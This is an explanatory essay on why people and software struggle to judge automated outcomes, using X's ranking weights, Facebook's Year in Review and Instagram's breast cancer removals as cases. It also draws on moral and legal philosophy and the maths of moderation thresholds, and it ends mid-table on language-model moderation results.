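# Why it is hard for people and machines to judge whether an automated outcome is good or bad

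## What is being judged, and what a verdict requires

An automated outcome is what happens to people because software, rather than a person, made a particular choice. Social media platforms produce enormous numbers of these outcomes. Whenever someone opens Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or X, a recommender system (software that selects and orders items for each user) determines which posts that person sees first and which never appear. Users, journalists, regulators and the companies then try to judge whether the result was good or bad, and the companies use other software for part of that work. Both people and machines find this difficult. Sometimes a fact is missing. In other cases everyone has the same facts and still disagrees, or someone has a clear opinion but no standing to impose it.

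### How ranking works

X is unusually easy to study, because the company, then called Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed the process from that release. When a user opened the "For You" timeline, the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half from accounts the user followed and the rest from elsewhere on the platform. A simple statistical model thinned out the pool. A neural network then took in several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past behaviour, and estimated how likely this user was to like each remaining post, repost it, reply to it, or react badly to it. A formula combined those estimates into one score per post, and the highest score went to the top:

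score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

In 2023, X's formula for scoring posts gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The version that X released in January 2026 has a newer prediction model, built on the same kind of network as a chatbot, but the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted reactions. Most large platforms do something similar. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) calls the formula a "value model", as some of the platforms do.

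The reactions in the formula are forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. A company may care more about revenue, or about whether users are still content a year from now, but nobody can measure how showing one post to one person affects either. Companies can measure engagement with every post within seconds, which is why it is central to these systems, as Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Engagement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company cares about.

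An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that three posts compete for the top of a feed and that only likes and replies count. A like has a weight of 0.5 throughout. The reply weight is first 13.5, X's figure from 2023, and then 5, the figure that X published in August 2026. (The probabilities are far higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic readable.)

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
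|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding photograph | 24% | 1% | 0.255 | 0.170 |
| A report on the local school | 14% | 1.5% | 0.2725 | 0.145 |
| A rant about cycle lanes | 4% | 2% | 0.290 | 0.120 |

With the older weight, the rant ranks first and the wedding last. The newer weight reverses the whole order, although the user, the posts and the predictions are the same.

Li and Gao describe the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as "a judgment made by the platform". Engineers can check a forecast against what happens. If the network gives a set of posts a 2% chance of a reply, about 2% of the viewers should reply. They can't check in the same way whether a reply is worth 27 likes. A company could make the weights testable by tuning them to best predict some further outcome, such as whether users return next month, but someone would still have to decide that this outcome is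 the one to aim at.

### Output, rule and system

A person who calls a feed bad may be judging a single output, such as the post at the top of one user's screen this morning. They may instead be judging the rule that produced it, in this case the formula and its weights, as applied to every user. Or they may be judging the whole system over time, including the users, authors and advertisers who change their behaviour once the rule is in force.

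In one case from Facebook's history, the three deserve different verdicts. In 2018 the company began to rank posts by a score for "meaningful social interactions", with the stated goal of showing people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. Narayanan pieced the formula together from Facebook's public statements and internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, and comments fell into the same category as reshares.

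Suppose a user's sister posts that her operation went well. Forty relatives comment, which gives the post a high score, and the user sees it at once. Almost anyone would call that output good. The rule is harder to grade. Giving weight to comments made some sense given the company's goal, because posts that matter to a family attract comments, but so do quarrels, and the formula had no term to distinguish them. Across the system as a whole, the same weights quite possibly made public argument worse. Facebook recognised in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation or other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the comment weight high. Narayanan suspects that this second change also backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, though he adds that nobody outside the company can be sure without more documents.

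Inferences from one of these objects to another are usually weak. A bad output, for example, is weak evidence against the rule that produced it. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. Any rule will therefore produce many poor recommendations. These systems are accurate in the aggregate, and a screenshot of one absurd recommendation is weak evidence about their overall performance.

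Judging the system by the rule is no safer. Companies usually evaluate a new rule with an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with users who keep the old one. These tests detect quick effects well but often miss slow ones, because few run long enough. Facebook ran a long test on notifications and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

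An ordinary A/B test also misses harms that affect both groups equally, however long it runs. If a ranking rule damages an election, it damages it for both groups, so the comparison shows no difference. Narayanan considers such harms impossible to measure even in theory. That may be slightly too strong, since comparing whole regions or countries could pick up part of the effect. Effects are also not proportional to their causes. In his simulation of a post spreading through a network, making the post 10% less likely to be seen barely changed its reach, while a 20% reduction cut its reach to a tenth.

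### Good for whom, and in what respect

An outcome can be good in three senses. It can be good for someone, meaning that it benefits a particular person or group. It can be good in one respect, meaning that it does well by one standard but may do badly by others. It can also be good all things considered, once every respect and everyone affected has been given due weight. Here, "verdict" means only this last kind of judgement.

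Much confusion comes from sliding between the three. A company that reports a rise in time spent and calls the change an improvement has shown that the feed did better in one respect. It has perhaps also shown that the change was good for the company. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute observes that feeds are in a literal sense "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second", because the attention that the feeds maximise is what platforms sell. Benefit to the user does not amount to a verdict either. Someone may thoroughly enjoy a false story about an election, and other people bear the cost. (Whether a pleasure like that is even good for the person who has it depends on one's theory of well-being.)

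A change can be an improvement by one standard and a loss by another even when no advertiser is involved. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* examined a feed that ranks posts by what users say they want instead of by predicted engagement. Angry, partisan and hostile posts became less common, but the change also risked reinforcing echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views like their own. Anyone judging the feed has to decide how much more agreement to accept in exchange for less anger, which they can't determine from the two measurements alone.

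It may not always be possible to judge an outcome by adding up its benefits and subtracting its costs. *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, separates effects on utility, roughly how much better or worse off people are, from violations of rights. Rights limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever the total of benefits and costs. The paper also separates harm that has already happened from exposure to risk, and holds that the exposure can itself be a wrong. For example, a doctor who treats a patient negligently has wronged the patient even if the patient recovers. By the same reasoning, a platform that leaves sensitive data open to theft may deserve a bad verdict even if no one steals the data.

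*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) is a serious attempt to list the respects in which an automated outcome can be good or bad. The team included researchers from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They merged four existing lists, including a survey of AI ethics policies and a large BBC study of its users, and added items from virtue ethics, the feminist ethics of care and African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association of companies, universities and civil society groups, then rated and discussed the draft. The paper discusses the resulting list under five themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, and safety.

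The authors do not claim that the list is complete or universal, and they say that its items conflict with each other. Free expression conflicts with safety when what one user wants to say makes another feel threatened. Privacy conflicts with usefulness if a platform could infer that a user has a disease and direct them to early help. Their hardest example is a user who seems to have an eating disorder and asks for dieting videos. If research indicates that such videos harm people with that condition, the platform must either override the user's request or grant it and expect harm. Listing both considerations does not determine which should take priority.

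Stray and colleagues suggest that designers who only want a system to avoid "bad" may still have to define "good". A ban on false news, for example, leaves thousands of permitted stories to rank, and any way of ranking them embodies a view of which are better. This is true even of showing the newest first. Narayanan points out that reverse chronological order is also an algorithm and has its own biases, for instance towards accounts that already have a large following.

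### Three questions inside one verdict

Someone might have written in August 2026 that X was right to make replies count for less. Defending that claim requires answering a factual question, an evaluative question and a question of authority.

The factual question is what happened, compared with what. Answering it requires estimating a counterfactual, here what users would have seen and done had X kept the old weight, and the answer depends on which alternative is chosen as the baseline. The evaluative question is which standard to use in judging whether the difference is an improvement. Fewer replies could mean fewer quarrels or fewer conversations, and a person can know exactly how many of each there were without knowing whether avoiding the quarrels was worth losing the conversations. The question of authority is who may decide. X's engineers, its owner, its users and a legislature are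 all candidates, and answering the first two questions does not settle which of them it should be.

Authority is part of the judgment, but it is the easiest of these to overlook because it can look like politics that begins after the judging is over. Stray and colleagues explain that people affected by a measurement have to be able to accept how it came about, so two metrics that behave identically in practice may still not be interchangeable. Product teams inside companies usually choose the metrics. In one exception, a project that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks, representatives of the groups involved helped write the ranking function.

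At X, the decision is made at a very senior level. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk, who owns the company, had announced two changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. Two months earlier, X had published its ranking code and the parameters that weigh each signal, but kept private the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Publication helps outsiders answer the factual question but gives them no say over the weights.

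The obvious alternative is to let users choose for themselves. *Alexandria (2025)* describes a browser extension that lets people pick the values they want more or less of in their feed. A large language model rates each post on those values from 0 to 2, and the extension reorders the feed to match. But it works on about 70 posts taken from the "For You" timeline, so it can only reorder posts that X's own ranking has already selected. Milano and colleagues worry that user controls in general shift responsibility onto people who may lack the time or skill to protect themselves.

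Real disputes usually involve all three questions, but one tends to cause most of the trouble, and the cases below are grouped by that question. In the earliest case, the trouble was that the software lacked a fact about one man's year.

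## How Facebook's Year in Review hurt a grieving father

In December 2014, Facebook's Year in Review feature offered users a ready-made album of their year. Software collected the photos with the most engagement and added a default caption: "It's been a great year! Thanks for being a part of it." Quartz's *The problem with Facebook's “Year in Review”* explains that users could change the photos and caption before sharing the album.

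Eric Meyer, a web designer in Ohio, decided not to make a Year in Review. His daughter Rebecca had died of brain cancer that June, on her sixth birthday. On Christmas Eve, Facebook advertised the feature in his feed anyway, with the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" and a picture of Rebecca's face, along with what The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook's 'great year' app brings pain to some users* (2014) described as clip art of people having a party. The advertisement kept reappearing with new festive backgrounds. Users could hide it through a menu, but Meyer suspected that many didn't know about that option.

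In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, Meyer (2014) attributed what happened to code that works in the overwhelming majority of cases. Most people's popular photographs show parties and holidays, and most people are glad to see them again. The designers had pictured such a user and had not thought enough about people whose year included a death, a divorce, a lost job or a long hospital stay. Meyer added that the same words would have been wrong if a person had said them, but were "just unfortunate" coming from code.

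He proposed that Facebook leave the picture out until it was sure the user wanted to see pictures from the year. He also proposed that it ask people whether they would like a preview and, if they said no, whether to try again later or never.

Jonathan Gheller, the product manager for Year in Review, emailed Meyer to apologise before the newspapers covered the story. He told the Washington Post that the app had been "awesome for a lot of people" but had brought Meyer "grief rather than joy". Shalby (2014) also reported this remark in *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'*. Gheller promised improvements but did not specify them. By 30 December, Facebook had changed the slideshow's closing line about a great year, according to Engadget's *Facebook says it 'can do better' with its 'Year in Review' slideshows* (2014).

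### What the likes measured

People press the same button to congratulate and to console. A photograph of a newborn and a photograph of a child who has just died can each draw a hundred likes and many comments, so these counts show that an event mattered to many people but not whether it was happy. Setting a higher threshold doesn't help, because the posts with the most responses still include both weddings and funerals.

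Selecting photographs for engagement may increase the share that concern a death. Suppose a site holds 100,000 photographs, and 100 of them concern a death. Half of those 100 draw more than 200 reactions, while only 1% of the others do. The site then has 50 popular photographs about a death and 999 about something else. Deaths account for 0.1% of all the photographs but almost 5% of the popular ones. These numbers are invented, but something similar will happen wherever bereavement draws more response than an ordinary day does.

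Meyer soon came across a second example. ThinkUp, a service that sent people reports on their use of social networks, sent him one that identified his most popular Twitter link, which was to Rebecca's obituary, with a cheerful message that people had loved what he had to say. In *Well, That Escalated Quickly*, Meyer (2014) used the episode to defend Facebook's staff against readers who had blamed the failure on privileged young programmers with no experience of pain, pointing out that two of the most caring people he knew had built ThinkUp and made the same mistake.

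### Which facts were missing

The obvious missing fact is that Rebecca had died. One commenter on Meyer's post thought Facebook could easily have detected such things with a filter that rejected any photograph if words such as "sorry", "condolences" or "praying" appeared in at least 10% of its comments. The commenter reckoned an intern could build it in a day. The filter would probably catch most photographs that people post as memorials, but it would miss a happy picture that became painful later. Another commenter's album featured a holiday photograph of the commenter, their wife of less than a year, and the man she later left the marriage for, and presumably nobody had written condolences under it.

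Even reliable knowledge of a death would not have been enough, because a filter that removed every photograph of the dead would have served some grieving people badly. One commenter, who had lost a father and three other people in 2014, found that the album began and ended with pictures of the father. It hurt, but the commenter posted the album anyway to share the reality of the year. Someone else, who had lost a mother in February, was upset because the album started in the spring and nothing earlier could be added, which felt like Facebook "somehow erasing my loss".

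Whether Facebook should have shown the picture depended on whether this person wanted to see it now, presented in this way. Facebook's records did not contain that information, and in some cases a person may not have formed a preference until someone asked. Instagram's removal of breast cancer photographs was different because the relevant context was visible and the software misread it.

To infer the answer, Facebook would have had to search comments, and perhaps private messages, for signs of death, and then keep some record of who was in mourning. Much of the text was already on its servers, so the added loss of privacy would have come mainly from drawing the inference and storing it. Advertisers and fraudsters would both have a use for a list of bereaved people. If Milano and colleagues are right that exposing someone to a risk can itself be a wrong, compiling the list would need a stronger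 justification than a better slideshow, even if nobody ever misused it.

Asking users whether they want a preview is easier than predicting how they will react, and it tells Facebook something more useful. Someone who declines may be a widow or may just find these albums tiresome, and Facebook doesn't need to know which. Meyer similarly wrote that reliable prediction might be impossible but that asking politely was not hard. Asking suits a feature that appears once a year, but a recommender system can't stop to ask about every post in a feed.

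### Can a reason change sides?

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has a general account of cases like this, which he calls holism about reasons. A feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason at all in another, or may even be a reason against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example about colour. Normally, if something looks red to me, that is a reason to believe that it is red. But if I believe that I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is no longer any reason to believe that the thing is red, and is instead a reason to believe that it is blue.

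Engagement appears to work the same way. A hundred responses to a wedding photograph are a reason to put it in a cheerful album, but if friends are responding to a photograph out of sympathy, more responses suggest a more serious loss, which is a reason not to surround the picture with balloons.

Dancy uses holism to defend particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply of principles. Generalists disagree, and one of their objections applies directly to the likes. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) objects that Dancy's examples concern reasons that are not ultimate. A like was perhaps only evidence that the user would enjoy the photograph, not a reason in its own right, and evidence can point either way while the underlying reason stays fixed. Crisp thinks that some reasons do stay fixed, for example that causing suffering to a non-rational being always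 counts against an action. It is less clear whether the same holds for a mourner who chooses to look at a painful photograph.

Generalists can also accept that likes sometimes count for showing a photograph and sometimes against it, and reply that the original principle left out exceptions. Take the principle that a promise is a reason to do what one promised. If someone objects that a promise to do something immoral gives no reason to do it, the generalist adds "unless the act is immoral". If someone objects that the promise was made at gunpoint, the generalist adds an exception for duress. The corresponding rule for Facebook would be to show the most popular photograph unless it shows somebody who has died, a former partner, or anything else the user would rather not see in this setting.

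Dancy answers that he sees no obvious point at which the additions must stop, and that they do a different job from the reason itself. The absence of duress enables a promise to count as a reason for keeping it, but is not itself a reason to keep it. So the long version guarantees that it contains a reason without being a better reason, and Dancy asks why a reason should need such a guarantee.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two of the generalists whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) discusses, respond that reasons may change sides in regular ways. If a finite number of features can act as reasons, and a finite number of conditions can enable or defeat them, someone could in principle write the whole pattern down. Programmers should find this plausible, because a reversal is easy to code:

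score = engagement × s, where s is +1 for a photograph that recalls a happy event and −1 for one that recalls a loss

Many ranking formulas are less flexible than this. X's formula gives a predicted reply the same weight whatever the reply is about, which is the kind of uniformity that Dancy denies. But replacing it with a formula that contains s only helps if the software can find out what s is. Facebook's software could not do that, and it still could not have done so if the generalists were right about everything.

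The distinction between a "standard" and a "guide", from the same literature, explains why. A standard is a principle that explains what makes an action right, while a guide is a principle that people can use when deciding what to do. "Buy low and sell high" is a good standard for investment but useless as a guide, and "Show people the memories that they would welcome" has the same problem. A generalist engineer will keep looking for a guide that comes closer to that standard, adding exceptions and collecting the data that each one requires. A particularist engineer will expect the list of exceptions to stay incomplete and will leave room for the user's judgement. Both could adopt Meyer's yes-or-no question, because it is a very simple rule that lets the user make the decision no one knew how to write a rule for.

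### Was it a bad decision?

Meyer's own post shows how a reasonable decision can turn out badly. He had expected two or three hundred readers, most of them colleagues. The post drew more than 630,000 page views in the last eight days of December, according to Guzman, a columnist on journalism ethics for the Columbia Journalism Review, and many of the new readers turned on the people who had built the feature. Meyer apologised to them publicly. When Guzman pressed him, he said he had apologised out of sympathy and did not think he had been wrong to write the post.

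People find this distinction hard to maintain. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this in five studies. In the first, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short accounts of medical decisions and rated the quality of the thinking behind each, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one account, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead with the operation. It succeeded in one version, and the man died in another. In other versions, the patient made the decision or had a liver ailment instead of a heart condition.

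| Decision to operate | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The students had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, so the outcome was no evidence of how good the decision was. They still rated the success higher in 44% of the matched pairs and the failure higher in 9%. They rated the two equally in the rest, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Across the five studies, participants who were asked whether outcomes should count generally felt that they should not.

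Twenty students are a small sample, but a larger study found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people and showed each person only one ending, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and a difference of 0.8 is by convention large. Among participants who said the outcome should not count, the difference was still 0.64.

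These findings are a reason to be suspicious of the outrage over Year in Review, but they don't clear Facebook of blame. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and nearly everyone who read about Meyer was in that position. Facebook's decision was also less of a gamble than a surgeon's decision about one patient, who will probably live, because Facebook had well over a billion users. If only one user in 100,000 had lost a child that year, that would be more than 10,000 parents. The company could not know who they were, but it was almost certain that some existed.

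A fair judgment of the design depends on whether someone at Facebook in November 2014, who had never heard of Meyer, had good reason to change it. Hindsight makes this hard to determine. Baron and Hershey suggest that a bad outcome draws attention to arguments against a decision that were just as sound beforehand, and Meyer's remedies may look more obvious now than they did then. Still, the case for them requires only the premise that some users had had a terrible year. Asking first would have required one extra tap from everyone else.

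Asking users first might also have led to many fewer shared albums, because people often ignore invitations they would have enjoyed accepting. An A/B test could have measured how many fewer. But a test that counted shared albums would not have measured the grief that asking first could have prevented.

Offering an album of the year was a reasonable decision, and most users seem to have liked it. But given what Facebook knew, it was a mistake to put the photograph into the advertisement before anyone had asked for it, with no obvious way to refuse. That would have been a mistake even if Meyer had never written about it. How much blame the designers deserve is a separate question. Meyer blamed them very little, and thought that designers everywhere, himself included, made the same mistake.

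In the spring of 2015, Meyer met Facebook's design and content teams. That December, in *A “Year in Review” Review*, Meyer (2015) called the new edition "a significant step forward", more respectful than the last but less lively. He also thought that On This Day, a feature that resurfaced old posts on their anniversaries, was worded with more awareness of possible harm. Meyer had advised the teams, so he was not a disinterested reviewer, but he also had more reason than most to be hard on the result.

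He praised the tone but did not mention whether Facebook had begun to ask people first. Tone can serve some of the same purpose as asking, because a caption that doesn't call the year great can appear above photos of a wedding or a funeral without the software having to distinguish between them.

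## Why Instagram's software removed photographs about breast cancer

In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer. Unlike in Eric Meyer's case, the image contained everything needed to judge it, and the company already had a rule that allowed it.

The post was a single pink image for Pink October, an international breast cancer awareness campaign. Under a Portuguese title, it showed eight photographs of symptoms with captions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five showed uncovered female nipples, while in the other three the nipples were out of shot or behind a hand. A classifier (a program that assigns items to categories) trained to identify nudity in photographs detected the post and removed it without involving a person. The user appealed to Facebook (now Meta), which owned Instagram, and then to the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up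 to review its decisions about what people may post.

According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, published on 28 January 2021, Facebook's Community Standards banned uncovered female nipples but made an exception for health-related situations, with "breast cancer awareness" as a listed example. Instagram had its own, shorter Community Guidelines, which mentioned mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but not breast cancer awareness. Facebook told the user that the post had broken the Guidelines, but told the Board that the Standards applied on Instagram too, which meant that the post had been allowed all along.

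Facebook restored the post in early December, after the Board selected the case, and then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed. If the company could end a case by correcting the error once the Board pointed it out, it could control which cases the Board heard. Pink October was also over by the time Facebook restored the post, so restoring it could not undo the harm.

Facebook wanted the Board to consider only the outcome, not whether a person or a program had produced it. The Board examined the method anyway, reasoning that when removal is fully automated, the content policies are "essentially embedded into code". The written exception did not help this user because the software in effect enforced a cruder rule.

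### What the Board ordered and what Meta changed

The Board ordered Facebook to leave the post up and made nine recommendations. Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020) explains that only the order was binding. Three recommendations were about making the Guidelines consistent with the Standards, and the other six were about automation. Among other things, the Board wanted Facebook to get better at detecting text on images, tell users when software had made a decision, let them appeal to a person, and regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals.

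Facebook rewrote the Guidelines to allow nudity in health-related situations, including breast cancer awareness. But it disputed the Board's explanation that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" on the image. Meta said the system did consider text, but couldn't allow every image that mentioned breast cancer because some people use the words to get forbidden images past it. It also said that posts about breast cancer were rare compared with posts that broke the nudity rule, so the system had few examples to learn from. Outsiders can't check this account, but it is plausible. If it is true, the software has to do more than read the text on an image to judge whether the image is allowed.

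In July 2021, the company deployed software that was better at identifying a breast cancer context from text. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), over 30 days in early 2023 the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the old system would have removed. The Board later quoted a figure of 1,000 for a slightly later period. Neither figure shows how many of those posts the reviewers allowed.

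InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, had told the Board that the removal was not an isolated incident (Monteiro, Martins and colleagues, 2021, *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*). In October and November 2024, Meta removed posts by fifteen more users in eleven countries, including drawings that explained how to check for symptoms and photographs of mastectomy scars. It restored all fifteen after the Board raised them. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) does not specify whether software or people had removed them. It records that Meta had declined to guarantee an appeal to a person and, in the Board's view, had never addressed the proposal for an audit. An audit would have measured how often Meta makes this mistake, which fifteen appeals can't show.

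### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about rules that produce results nobody wanted. Their standard example comes from the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are debatable. Hart thought that general words must have a core of settled meaning, because otherwise people could not communicate rules, and that a "penumbra" of doubtful cases surrounds this core.

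In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Lon Fuller asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought no one could tell whether the rule against vehicles applied without asking what it was for. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) points out that if the aim is to keep visitors safe, for instance, the truck poses no comparable risk.

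Fuller's second example is a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another arrives with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has broken the rule as written. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined only the man with the blanket would be unfaithful to the law. Frederick Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers this the better example, because a truck on a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle, whereas the passenger is undeniably asleep.

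The Brazilian post was like the dozing passenger, because the nipples were uncovered on any reading of the word. A pornographic picture with "breast cancer" typed across it is more like the man with the blanket, because a filter that allowed every image with those words would let it through.

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) explains that no drafting can avoid this entirely, because rules are generalisations. A minimum driving age of sixteen excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and lets some reckless adults drive. Officials could ignore the limit whenever it gave the wrong answer, but then it would no longer constrain them. For Schauer, a generalisation is a rule only to the extent that people follow it even when it serves its purpose badly.

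Fuller's approach would not have been enough to justify keeping the Brazilian post. Facebook said it restricted nudity because some users are sensitive to it and because the restriction helps to keep out images of children and images shared without consent. The second reason did not apply to the post, but the first counted against it, since someone who dislikes seeing nudity may dislike it in a medical picture too. The exception reflects a further judgement that health information is worth some discomfort. Schauer distinguishes the justification behind a particular rule from everything else that matters, and here the rule's justification conflicted with the value of health information.

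One reason to keep the rule, rather than tell reviewers to do whatever is best in each case, is predictability. Schauer describes a driver on the way to a picnic who sees the "No Vehicles" sign and turns around without needing a judge. A cancer charity planning a campaign similarly wants to know beforehand which pictures it may use. Another reason is equal treatment. Two reviewers who each follow their own sense of decency will often treat the same photograph differently, and the user who gets the stricter reviewer has a fair complaint.

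Schauer thinks people often overstate the argument from predictability, and he puts more weight on limiting the power of those who enforce rules. A police officer who may fine anyone driving above 55 miles per hour has less power than one told to "ensure safe driving", and withholding that power means accepting some bad results. This seems right for platforms. Many people would accept an occasional silly removal if the alternative were thousands of anonymous reviewers deciding what is good for the public to see.

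A large platform also needs instructions that thousands of people and several programs can apply quickly, and these instructions grow longer as the platform adds exceptions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of Bluesky, a smaller social network, and more than 26,000 in Meta's.

Schauer thinks American judges usually take a middle course, following a legal rule unless a quick look turns up a strong reason against it. Meta's 2021 change works similarly. Text about breast cancer can lead the software to send a nude picture to a person for review instead of removing it, though the text alone doesn't clear the picture.

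### Ninety-nine per cent accurate

Meta told the Board that it typically automates a type of removal only when the software is at least as accurate as its reviewers. But when violations are rare, even very accurate software can remove many innocent posts. Suppose a classifier correctly judges 99% of the posts that break a rule and 99% of the posts that don't. If it checks ten million posts, of which 1% break the rule, it will correctly remove about 99,000 posts and wrongly remove about 99,000 others.

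Of the 100,000 posts that break the rule, the classifier removes 99,000 and misses 1,000. Of the 9,900,000 permitted posts, it wrongly removes 1%, which is also 99,000. Half of the posts it removes should therefore have stayed up. The classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of post, but there are 99 times as many permitted ones. A program that removed nothing would also be 99% accurate on these ten million posts.

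A classifier usually produces a probability, and the company chooses a threshold above which to remove a post. Large language models have not changed this. In the system that *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes, a model reads the policy, the post and some details of the account, and the engineers apply a threshold to the probability that it gives. Here is what three thresholds might do to the ten million posts, again with invented numbers:

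| Threshold | Permitted posts removed | Violating posts missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 297,000 | 300 | 297,300 |
| Middle | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| High | 9,900 | 10,000 | 19,900 |

The high threshold makes the fewest errors, but that makes it the best choice only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches another 9,000 violations but removes another 89,100 permitted posts. The move is worthwhile only if missing a violation is at least about ten times as bad as removing a permitted post. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one is worthwhile only if it is at least about 283 times as bad.

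The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let W be the harm of a wrongful removal, M the harm of a miss, and p the probability that a post breaks the rule. Removing the post causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × W, and leaving it up causes an expected harm of p × M. Removing it is therefore better when

p > W / (W + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the company should remove anything with a probability above 10%. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 90%. W and M are value judgements that the company has to make, like the weight of a reply in X's ranking formula.

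The Board accepted that a platform may need to remove child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images automatically, because the harm is immediate and irreparable. But it wanted Facebook to remove them under its rules on sexual exploitation, instead of enforcing the ordinary nudity rule too aggressively. In the formula, M is enormous for an abuse image and small for a medical diagram, so the two should have different thresholds.

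Human review can reduce both errors, but it takes a lot of labor. At the middle threshold, the invented classifier flags 198,000 posts. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, checking them all takes 1,650 hours, and reviewers will also make mistakes.

### Who bears the errors

A total of 99,000 wrongful removals could be spread evenly across users or concentrated on a few groups. In the Brazilian case, the Board worried about the effect on women. Because Facebook's rule treated female and male nipples differently, inaccurate enforcement would mostly silence women on a subject that affects their health.

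Maarten Sap and colleagues found a similar problem with language in 2019. Classifiers for toxic speech flagged tweets in African American English more often than other tweets. The classifiers had learned this pattern from people's labels, and people often disagree about what is offensive. A company could have lowered its overall error rate and still removed far too many posts by Black users.

Many platforms used Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring tool that is now being phased out. They have since begun replacing such tools with language models that read a policy written in ordinary English. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether these models can recognise slurs that a community has reclaimed and uses with pride or affection. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, and compared labels from members of the relevant communities with the output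 of four general-purpose models and four systems built for moderation.

None of the eight reliably matched the communities' judgements, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions to the instructions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. But the models date from around 2024, and some of the moderation systems only report whether a text is unsafe, so Chance and Chang had to count "unsafe" as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. Reclaimed slurs are also a much narrower subject than dialect. The audit is good evidence that a related bias persisted after the move to language models, but it can't show how large the bias is in the newest ones.

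### How well language models moderate

Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models, among them Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, on 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and often images. Two of the researchers independently judged each post against Bluesky's policy, and a third resolved disagreements. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, they judged 2.7% to be violations. The models and Bluesky's own moderation system, which combines software and people, did as follows on that sample:

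| System | Share of its flags that were correct | Share of violations it found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% |

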